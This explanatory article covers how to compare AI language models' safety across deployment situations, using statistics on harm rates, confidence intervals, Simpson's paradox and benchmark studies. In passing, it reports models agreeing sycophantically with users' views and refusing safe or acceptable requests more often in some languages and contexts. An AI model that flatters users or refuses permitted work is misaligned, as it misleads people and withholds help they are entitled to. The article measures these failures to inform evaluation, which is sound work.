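# Comparing AI models on safety by deployment situation rather than on averages

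## Why two models with equal average scores can carry different risks

Developers and buyers compare the safety of AI language models by testing each model on a set of prompts or tasks. A judge, either a person or another model, uses a stated scoring rule to mark each response as harmful or not. The share of harmful responses is the model's harm rate. Most published comparisons rank models by a single harm rate averaged over the whole set.

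Conditions of actual use vary a lot, though. One person asks a short question in a chat window, another has the model run code and send email for an hour, and a third writes to it in Swahili. A deployment situation is a set of such conditions that someone can identify before the model responds. If one model is safer in some situations and the other is safer in the rest, their averages depend on how much weight each situation gets.

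Take two invented models, A and B, with two uses:

| | Harm rate of A | Harm rate of B | Safety difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 1% | 3% | −2 points |
| Work with tools | 3% | 1% | +2 points |
| Average, if both uses are equally common | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The safety difference is A's harm rate minus B's in the same situation, so a negative value favours A. The difference between the averages is a weighted sum of these differences:

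$$D=\sum_s w_s\,(h_{A,s}-h_{B,s})$$

Here $h_{A,s}$ and $h_{B,s}$ are the two models' harm rates in situation $s$, and $w_s$ is the share of use that falls in that situation. The shares add up to 1 and make up the deployment mix. With equal shares, $D = 0.5\times(-2)+0.5\times(+2)=0$. The two differences cancel, even though each is as large as the average harm rate.

If 90% of use involves tools, A's overall harm rate becomes $0.1\times1\%+0.9\times3\%=2.8\%$, and B's becomes $0.1\times3\%+0.9\times1\%=1.2\%$. Over a million uses, A would produce 28,000 harmful responses and B would produce 12,000, although neither model has changed. If $t$ is the share of use that involves tools, A's rate minus B's is $4t-2$ percentage points, which is zero only when $t$ is one half. Anyone who chooses a model by its average score is therefore also choosing how much weight each situation gets, whether or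 not they realize it.

A benchmark's average also depends on how many tests of each kind it includes. Suppose a benchmark has 500 chat prompts and 100 tool tasks and averages over all 600. Tool tasks then count for one sixth of the average, and A scores 1.3% against B's 2.7%. A company whose staff use the model mostly with tools would conclude that A is twice as safe, although A is more than twice as harmful as B in that company's use.

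Statisticians call a difference that changes in size or direction from one situation to another an interaction. The interaction is a reversal if A is safer in one situation and B is safer in another. Many interactions are not reversals. For example, if A led by one point in chats and by five in tool work, A would be safer under any mix of the two, and only the size of its lead would depend on the mix.

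Real test results can resemble the invented table. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 on prompts from ten domains, such as misinformation, self-harm and privacy. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave safe responses 86.2% of the time on average and Claude Sonnet 4 86.0%, but Haiku's worst domain score was 45.5% and Sonnet's was 31.8%. Haiku therefore led by at least 13.7 points in the domain where Sonnet did worst, and Sonnet must have led in at least one of the other nine for the averages to be nearly equal. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because the two worst scores differ by only three safe responses (10 and 7 out of 22).

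Models with equal scores can also fail in different ways. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give in industrial settings, describes two systems with the same aggregate score. One is poorly calibrated when the evidence it receives has degraded, while the other often picks an action that is acceptable but less useful. This difference would matter in a plant with unreliable sensors.

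Two sets of results can also agree fairly well overall but differ in the details. *SameFact* (2026) presented the same safety facts to models through different response formats. Across combinations of model and safety factor, results from two of the formats had a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but nearly a third of the pairwise orderings differed between them.

### Three things a tie can mean

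A report that two models tie on safety may mean that their average scores are equal, that they are equally safe in every situation, or that a test found no significant difference between them. People easily confuse these claims, which have different consequences for a buyer.

Two models with equal average scores for one mix of uses can have different averages for another. A and B tie only when chat and tool use have equal shares. Equality in every situation is a much stronger condition, because the averages then agree whatever the mix, and a buyer can choose on price. A and B don't meet it, since they differ in both chat and tool use. A test that finds no significant difference implies neither kind of equality, because its result depends on the data as well as the models.

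### What a limited number of test cases can show

A tester sees only a sample of the cases a model could meet. Another sample drawn the same way would give a somewhat different harm rate. So would a second run on the same cases, because language models vary their answers. The gap between the measured rate and the true one is sampling error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the error due to the choice of questions from the error due to the model's varying answers. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the error due to varying answers.

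The standard error expresses the typical size of sampling error. For a harm rate $h$ measured on $n$ independent cases, it is $\sqrt{h(1-h)/n}$ (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), and the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If A causes harm in 30 of 1,000 tool tasks, its measured rate is 3%, with a standard error of about 0.5 points and an interval from 1.9% to 4.1%. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value if testers computed them repeatedly and all the assumptions held, not the probability that a particular interval contains it (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*).

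Some test sets contain the same question in many languages, or several questions about one passage. These cases are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of independent cases would. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which assumes independence. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

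To compare two models, a tester should look at the interval around the difference between their harm rates. Suppose the tester gives A and B 1,000 tool tasks each, different ones for each model, and observes harm rates of 3% and 1%. The difference is 2 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the models were equally safe and the other assumptions held, a gap this large would occur less than one time in twenty. With only 100 tasks each and the same observed rates, the interval runs from about −1.9 to +5.9. This interval includes zero, so the tester must report no significant difference.

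Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If one model's true rate of harm is 3% and the other's is 1%, a test with 1,000 tasks per model has nearly 90% power. With 100 tasks per model, power is below 20%, so most such tests would miss a threefold difference in harm.

A tester can gain statistical power without writing new cases by giving both models the same ones, which is called a paired comparison. Wang explains this with an example about exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may just have had easier questions, so the gap means less than it would if both had taken the same exam. In a paired comparison, the tester analyses the difference between the models on each case, which removes the effect of the difficulty they share. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions,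 Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing and by 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

How much pairing helps depends on whether the models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose A and B answer the same 1,000 tool tasks, and A causes harm in 30 and B in 10. If all ten of B's failures are among A's thirty, pairing narrows the interval around the 2-point difference to between 1.1 and 2.9 points. If the models never fail on the same task, pairing doesn't narrow the interval. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, and calls the reduction in error "free".

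Two models can differ in safety even when a statistical test finds no significant difference between their average scores. Contreras found no significant difference between any pair of 20 models after correcting for multiple comparisons, although their averages ranged from 86.2% down to 52.4%. That is a range from about 14% unsafe responses to about 48%. Contreras attributes the result to the small sample of ten domain scores per model. The use of an unpaired analysis probably contributed, because it counted the large spread between easy and hard domains as noise even though all the models shared it.

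The opposite mistake is to treat every step in a ranking as a real difference. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analyses a public comparison and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction. For those pairs, the data can't show whether the models differ.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no difference. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed one. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional significance test can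 provide evidence against "no difference" but never for it. Showing that two models are equally safe requires a different kind of test that can rule out every difference large enough to matter.

### Cancellation and Simpson's paradox

The tie between A and B is a case of cancellation: the safety differences point in opposite directions, and the average adds them up to zero. People often confuse it with Simpson's paradox, in which the differences in every group point the same way and the combined figures point the other way. Here is a case with two more invented models, C and D, whose operators have kept records of 10,000 uses each:

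| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 10 harmful of 1,000 (1%) | 180 harmful of 9,000 (2%) |
| Work with tools | 450 harmful of 9,000 (5%) | 60 harmful of 1,000 (6%) |
| All uses | 460 harmful of 10,000 (4.6%) | 240 harmful of 10,000 (2.4%) |

C is safer than D in both chats and tool work. Its overall harm rate is still almost double D's because C did mostly tool work, which is riskier for both models, while D did mostly chats. If both had split their work evenly between the two, C would have caused harm in 3% of uses and D in 4%.

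Each overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) presents a theorem showing that the overall comparison can reverse the comparison within every group only if the two sides have different mixes of groups. It also cites early Covid-19 data in which the death rate among patients was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

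Simpson's paradox can't occur when a tester gives both models the same cases, because the mix is then the same for both. Cancellation still can, as it does with A and B at equal shares. Simpson's paradox can distort comparisons built from usage logs or incident reports, where each model has had different customers and tasks. Recalculating both rates with one common mix removes the paradox, but no common mix removes a reversal between A and B, because the right choice between them depends on the use.

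*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses the term Simpson's paradox more loosely, in a study of models before and after training against bias. An analysis that ignored context showed no side effects on other kinds of bias, but splitting the results by context revealed significant worsening in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. If the questions were the same before and after training, differences in the mix of questions cannot explain this. Averaging instead dilutes or offsets the harm in some contexts, which is closer to cancellation.

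Unequal mixes can reverse a comparison between averages. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes proposed by five AI coding agents, programs that write and submit code largely on their own. It measured whether projects accepted the changes, not whether the changes caused harm, but the same arithmetic applies to harm. Projects accepted 53.8% of the changes that credited a co-author, normally a human, and 79.8% of those that did not. Yet within four of the five agents, projects accepted co-authored changes more often, by 41 points for GitHub Copilot and 33 for Devin. Most of the reversal came from OpenAI's Codex, which supplied 65% of all the changes, had a high acceptance rate and almost never credited a co-author.

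However, splitting data into groups removes only the distortion from the variable that defines the groups, so splitting by agent did not rule out other distortions. When Yu and colleagues compared changes within the same code repository, Devin's advantage for co-authored work fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Copilot's fell to 4.8 points once they also excluded changes consisting of a single commit (one saved step of work), many of which were unfinished drafts. Copilot's remaining advantage was not statistically significant, but only 38 of its remaining changes lacked a co-author, so the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

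A difference in task mix can also occur alongside a possible reversal in ranking. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, analysed 7,156 changes drawn from the same collection. Acceptance ranged from 66.1% for new features to 82.1% for documentation, and the agents had different shares of each kind of task. Projects accepted 77.9% of Codex's changes and 61.6% of Devin's overall, but 59.6% of Codex's and 64.7% of Devin's changes to software tests. Only six of the 64 comparisons within kinds of task were significant after correction, all of them for bug fixes or new features. These six included Codex's lead over Devin on bug fixes but not Devin's lead on tests.

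## What counts as a deployment situation

A deployment situation can be as broad as "short chats" or as specific as "a patient writes in Turkish, through a clinic's app, to a model that can look up appointments". To define it exactly, let $x$ stand for everything in place before the model responds: the user's message, the earlier conversation, the standing instructions, the tools, and whatever the tester or deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use) knows about the user. A rule $g$ sorts every such $x$ into one situation. The harm rate of model A in situation $s$ is then

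$$h_{A,s}=P(\text{A's response is harmful}\mid g(x)=s)$$

Since $x$ doesn't include the response, the rule puts a case in the same group whichever model answers it.

*Context Reasoner* (2025) describes a similar definition from privacy theory. In Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a context has five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Changing only the recipient of a patient's records can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation.

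A harm category, such as fraud or self-harm, describes what could go wrong, while a situation describes the conditions in which it could happen. Testers can combine the two. For example, *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models with two prompts for each combination of 335 harm categories and four languages, or 2,680 prompts in total. A situation can include the topic of a request, but not the kind of harm that a response caused. The topic can be included because a deployer can often predict it. A debt-advice service, for instance, will mostly get questions about money.

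A benchmark is a collection of test cases, which may come from one situation or from dozens. A single prompt is one case. A tester who repeats one prompt a thousand times learns how often the model fails on that wording, but needs many different prompts to estimate the harm rate for the situation.

### Why the conditions must come before the response

Suppose models E and F receive the same 1,000 risky requests. E refuses 900 and answers 100, and 50 of its answers are harmful. F refuses 500 and answers 500, and 100 of its answers are harmful. Across all 1,000 requests, E's harm rate is 5% and F's is 10%. A tester who counts only answered requests gets 50% for E and 20% for F, and wrongly concludes that F is safer. Those percentages describe different sets of requests, because each model's refusals determined which requests were counted.

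This mistake is harder to spot in usage logs. People may give up on a model that refuses a lot and keep talking to one that flatters them, so conversation length partly depends on the model. Length is a proper condition if the tester's script fixes it at 20 turns. Likewise, a situation can be defined by whether the agent may delete files, but not by whether it did, because deleting a file is an outcome.

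### The main dimensions

Language is one of the easier conditions to identify. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gave two models the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The other model refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it refused more safe prompts in the other languages (13% to 24%) than in English (6.4%). However, 22 of the 61 model configurations examined in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) were more vulnerable in English than in languages with few training resources.

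A change of language often comes with a change of setting. Someone who writes in Korean will often ask about Korean institutions, whereas a translated test prompt may still refer to American ones. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the two by writing 670 harmful requests in four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or Korean setting. Across 14 models and the whole benchmark, a risk score from 0 to 100 was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower with a Korean setting than with an American one. For two models built for Korean, the effect of language depended on the setting even after correction for multiple tests.

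Models that perform about equally well on single messages can perform differently in longer conversations. Anthropic tested how its Claude models respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. On single messages with clear risk, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 98.7%. In conversations of several turns, the figures were 86% and 78%. The longer tests used different scenarios and added criteria such as whether the model asked clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole gap. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of length varied by model. As conversations with misleading content grew longer, Qwen2.5 gave fewer correct answers and fewer "I don't know" answers. Phi-4 answered "I don't know" much more often when the content was misleading.

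Tools let a model cause harm directly, for instance by sending money instead of giving bad advice about it. *SameFact* contains 300 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair propose the same tool call, but a single fact, such as whether a record authorises the action, makes the call safe in one and unsafe in the other. The response format is also a condition, since changing it can reorder the results. Another condition is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, splits its tasks or calls it repeatedly.

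A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that they handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, largely fixed the problem. A company that builds a product on these models with its own system prompt can't assume it gets the same protection. Conversely, Anthropic ran the tests behind the 86% and 78% above without the claude.ai system prompt, so those figures don't measure what claude.ai users get.

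The sector affects both who the users are and what counts as harm. For example, doing a task for someone is normal in an office but can be harmful in a school if the task is a pupil's homework. For *CASTLE*, Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026) built 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English from 15 educational risks, such as academic misconduct, and 14 student attributes, such as age and emotional state. When given only a student's question, each of the 18 models tested averaged below 2.5 on a five-point safety scale. These scores can't show that education is riskier than other uses without a comparable test in another sector.

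Users also differ in their purposes. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added a line to 50 cybersecurity requests stating that the user was doing a lab assignment, defending a company's systems, testing a client's security or running a benchmark. Three of the five models changed little. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused 54.5% of risky requests without the added line, but only 20.8% to 50.6% with it, depending on the stated purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but answered fewer of the acceptable ones. A tester can identify the purpose a user states but cannot tell whether it is true.

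### Vulnerable users and *Safe for Whom?*

The same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much this changes safety scores. They used Reddit posts to produce 48 general questions about health and personal finance, such as how to lose weight without a gym. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account money, health and social support.

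GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any user profile. OpenAI's o3 then acted as the judge and scored each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It scored the same responses twice, first for a generic user and then with the profiles provided, so only the judge's information about the user changed.

| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
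|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| **Health** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

Scores for highly vulnerable users were 1.8 to 2.2 points lower than scores with no user profile. One response to the weight-loss question recommended regular weighing and eating a bit less. The judge gave it 5 for a generic user but no more than 3 for a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia.

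All three models show this shift. Within each domain, the fall differs by at most 0.13 points between models, and GPT-5 comes first and Claude Sonnet 4 last in every column. A buyer would therefore rank the models the same way for every type of user. In health, GPT-5's lead over Sonnet 4 shrinks from 0.53 points for medium vulnerability to 0.21 for high, but each model's score has a standard error of about 0.1, so the change may be noise.

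The scoring rule could account for about half of the two-point fall. When the judge had a user's profile, its instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, but its instructions for a generic user had no such adjustment. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check the judge's scores against human experts' scores, and they advise caution about the exact magnitudes.

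A second experiment added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. With five facts, the gap between the two kinds of score for highly vulnerable users shrank from nearly 2 points to about 0.8 in finance, and from just over 2 to about 1.4 in health. All three models again followed the same pattern. Results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention, largely because the two lists overlapped.

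### Hard cases

*Safe for Whom?* is a borderline case, because the models in its first experiment received no information about who was asking. It still fits the definition, which requires only that someone can identify the conditions. For example, a clinic may know that its patients are vulnerable even if they don't mention it in their messages.

A user who switches language midway seems to be in two situations. The simplest solution is to treat mixed-language conversations as a separate situation. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) offers some support for this, citing research by Yoo and colleagues in which models handled identical content differently when languages were mixed. But if a user changes to Hindi because the model refused in English, the switch is a result of the model's behaviour, so grouping conversations by it partly groups them by outcome. A tester can avoid this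 by scripting the switch at a fixed turn.

Even with a script, two models will have had different conversations by turn ten, because each writes its own replies. Anthropic removed this difference in another test by having newer models continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. This test measures how well a model recovers from another model's bad start, which is a different situation from a conversation it has conducted from the beginning.

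The relevant history can also extend beyond one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look harmless until they are read alongside signs of distress in an earlier chat. If a product carries such information forward, it is part of the deployment situation, and a test that shows the model only the last message does not reproduce that situation.

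An agent's task can change during a run. If the user sends new instructions at step 20, the tester can schedule the same change for both models and treat it as a test condition. If the agent drifts into a new task on its own, the drift counts as an outcome, and the run stays in its original situation. Long runs may still need their own situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that, during limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, the company saw failures that its existing tests had not captured and paused access.

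Only the deployer knows about some situations. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer disclose personal information inappropriately. What is appropriate varies between organisations and cultures, so the paper recommends adapting its scenarios and norms to each deployment. A public benchmark can't include a hospital's own rules about who may see which record, so the hospital has to write test cases for those rules and define what counts as harm in them.

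### How finely to divide situations

Broad situations can hide differences between models. Across the four languages of *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.53 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.52, where 1 means refusing every harmful request and 0 means complying fully with all of them. In English alone, Gemini scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.49. Each language supplied a quarter of the prompts, so the averages over Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese must be about 0.49 for Gemini and 0.53 for DeepSeek. The near-tie therefore hides a large lead for Gemini in English and a small one for DeepSeek in the other three languages, though DeepSeek's lead is too small to be sure of. The average over those three may hide differences too.

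A narrowly defined situation can contain too few cases to support any conclusion. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 6 of the 25 Yoruba prompts in one set. That is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 41%. A small model labelled the responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Across all five non-English languages and both sets of prompts, 35 of 375 responses were unsafe, compared with none of 75 in English. The pooled result is stronger evidence of a gap, but it isn't specific to Yoruba. Larger benchmarks have the same problem. Lee and colleagues had 1,235 tasks, but only about 35 paired tasks per model covered leaks of sensitive military and infrastructure information, and they call those results for individual models exploratory.

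Every case also belongs to many groups. One conversation may be long, be in Turkish and involve tools. If most of a benchmark's Turkish cases are also long, a tester can't tell whether language or length explains a difference in results. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem for language and setting by testing every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. In *CASTLE*, a student's age, gender, stage of schooling, emotional state and intensity of emotion have 21,312 possible combinations. Combining these with the 15 risks gives about 320,000 groups, more than three times the number of scenarios, although many combinations are implausible, such as a seven-year-old at university.

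The weights in a deployment mix add up to 1 only if each use falls in exactly one situation. If a tester reports results by language and again by length, each use is counted twice, so the two sets of results can't be combined in one average. To keep the number of situations manageable, testers can split only on conditions that a deployer could act on and that might affect the two models differently. They should choose the split before they see the results, because searching through enough groups afterwards will turn up some large differences by chance.

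## Evidence that models change places between situations

A new situation can change a comparison between two models in three ways. Both models may do worse by about the same amount, which leaves the choice between them as it was. The gap may widen or narrow while the same model stays ahead. Or the order may reverse. Here are invented harm rates for two models in an easy situation and in three harder ones:

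| | Harm rate of A | Harm rate of B | Safety difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy situation | 2% | 4% | −2 points |
| Equally harder for both | 6% | 8% | −2 points |
| Wider gap | 6% | 12% | −6 points |
| Reversed order | 12% | 8% | +4 points |

Only the wider gap and the reversed order are interactions. Whether a gap counts as wider depends on whether it is measured in points or as a ratio, but a reversal shows up on either scale. B is twice as harmful as A in both the first and third rows, so the gap has grown in points while the ratio has stayed the same.

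Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the safety differences in two situations, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the changes in each model's harm rate from the first to the second. Then

$$d_2=d_1+(\Delta_A-\Delta_B)$$

The order reverses only if the safer model's harm rate rises relative to the other's by more than the original gap. In the last row, A's harm rate starts two points below B's but rises by 10 points while B's rises by 4, so the order reverses. Models that start far apart can even move in opposite directions without changing places.

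### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same test questions in four configurations:

- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it in a single call.
- ReAct: the model can reason, call a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the first answer for safety and accuracy, and the model may then revise it once.
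- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers. Only the splitting and combining steps see the original question.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The third benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look suspicious. The fourth, a sycophancy benchmark, describes a user who holds a view on a topic and then asks for the model's opinion. A response counts as safe if it doesn't side with the user. The October 2026 version of the study analyses 60,112 scored responses. An earlier version detected refusals by keyword. Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

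Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this share by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence intervals 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.2 to 1.5). Both effects were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

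The results for individual models differ a lot from these pooled effects. The table gives each model's share of safe responses, so higher is better:

| | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
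| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

All three patterns appear under map-reduce. GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lose 6 to 7 points, a nearly equal shift. Opus loses 15.5 points and Llama gains 0.9, so Opus still leads Llama, but by 1.8 points instead of 18.2. DeepSeek and Llama change places, with DeepSeek leading by 3.2 points when called directly and trailing by 12.8 under map-reduce. If the responses were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.7 to 5.7 points for DeepSeek's lead and 10 to 15 for Llama's, so sampling error is unlikely to explain either lead.

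Gemini seems to be the safest model in every configuration, but its average leaves out the sycophancy benchmark, on which all the other models scored lowest. Gringras dropped Gemini's sycophancy results because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. A fairer comparison uses only the bias and truthfulness questions, which both Gemini and Opus answered. When the models were called directly, the published rates imply that Opus was safe about 95.5% of the time on these questions and Gemini 93.5%. Under map-reduce, Opus drops to 81.4% and Gemini to 91.9%. This is another apparent reversal, which the unequal sets of benchmarks had hidden. Opus's two-point lead in direct calls is uncertain, though, because part of it comes from Gemini answers that the scoring program couldn't read and counted as unsafe.

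### Opposite changes on the same sycophancy questions

Map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.4 points, from 33.8% to 34.2%, but this average hides large differences between models. On the same 500 questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's share by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

| | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
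| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Opus and Llama move far in opposite directions but don't change places. Opus's lead shrinks by 35.6 points, from 38.0 to 2.4. Opus does change places with GPT-5.2, leading by 6.5 points when called directly and trailing by 13.6 under map-reduce. The direct lead only just exceeds sampling error, with an interval of about 0.3 to 12.7 points, but Opus also leads by about 5 points under both ReAct and the critic.

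All five models rank in the same order in the first three columns. A buyer who tested them directly would have learned the right order for ReAct and the critic, but not for map-reduce.

How each model splits up a question may be part of the explanation. Gringras searched the sub-questions for mentions of the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus included such details for 50.4% of the questions and Llama for 25.8%. Opus gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time when it included them and 46.0% when it left them out. For Llama, the rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. This analysis was exploratory, and the questions where a model mentions the user's politics may be the ones most likely to draw sycophantic answers anyway.

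### The part played by answer format

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually separates the question from its answer options. In a sample of 150 runs that included questions without options, signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the prompts for the splitting step, but in at most five of the prompts for any one sub-question. The model therefore worked on an open question and had to match its result to the options at the end.

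To measure the effect of losing the answer options, Gringras added them back to every sub-question in 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA cases. This recovered 91% of the safety lost under map-reduce for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. It also nearly removed the clearest reversal in the study. When called directly, DeepSeek gave 162 safe answers on these cases and Llama gave 158. Under ordinary map-reduce they gave 101 and 143, and with the options restored they gave 141 and 143. A company that sends open questions through map-reduce has no options to lose, so it shouldn't expect DeepSeek to fall as far behind Llama.

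A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions on five models. The share of safe answers was higher on the open-ended versions, by 19.6 percentage points for sycophancy, 5.7 for TruthfulQA and 4.8 for BBQ. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share of correct answers was 9.2 points lower on the open-ended versions. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring.

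Format also changed which model came first on the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended form. DeepSeek and Mistral also changed places, while Llama came last in both formats. On BBQ, the open-ended format mainly narrowed the gap between models. Scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple-choice form and from 97.5% to 100% in open-ended form, where they were too close to the maximum to differ much.

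The format experiment also casts some doubt on the reversal between Opus and GPT-5.2. In the main study, Opus led on 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions answered directly. In the format experiment, GPT-5.2 led by 15 points on 70 such questions, each answered once directly and once through a scaffold that included the whole question at every step. Chance could account for much of this disagreement because the format experiment used so few questions, but the order of the two models in ordinary multiple-choice use is still less certain than the main table suggests.

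### How far an average predicts a model's rank

Gringras also estimated how well a model's average would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The measure, called a generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variation between models' averages that reflects lasting differences between the models:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mc}/n_c+\sigma^2_{mb}/n_b+\sigma^2_{mcb}/(n_c n_b)}$$

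Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance from overall differences between models. The terms $\sigma^2_{mc}$ and $\sigma^2_{mb}$ are the variances from models responding differently to configurations and to benchmarks, and $\sigma^2_{mcb}$ covers everything specific to one combination of model, configuration and benchmark. The study had four configurations ($n_c$) and four benchmarks ($n_b$). If $G$ is near 1, the models would keep their relative positions on a new set of scaffolds and benchmarks. If it is near 0, their averages are almost useless for predicting how they would compare there.

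The estimate of $G$ is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to show whether the average is reliable, so it gives no grounds for relying on it. The width is mainly due to having complete data for only five models. The estimate is also unstable, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. Differences in how models responded to benchmarks made up about 59% of the variance in this analysis, so most of the uncertainty about rank comes from benchmarks rather than scaffolds. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise $G$ to only 0.51.

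An analysis of the individual responses gives similar results. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in whether a response is safe. Differences between models that depend on the benchmark explain 1.9%, slightly more than the 1.5% explained by overall differences between models. The scaffold explains 0.5%, and differences between models that depend on the scaffold explain another 0.5%. Both scaffold shares are small partly because they average over ReAct and the critic, which had little effect, and over models such as Opus and Llama, which changed in opposite directions.

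Gringras states several limits:

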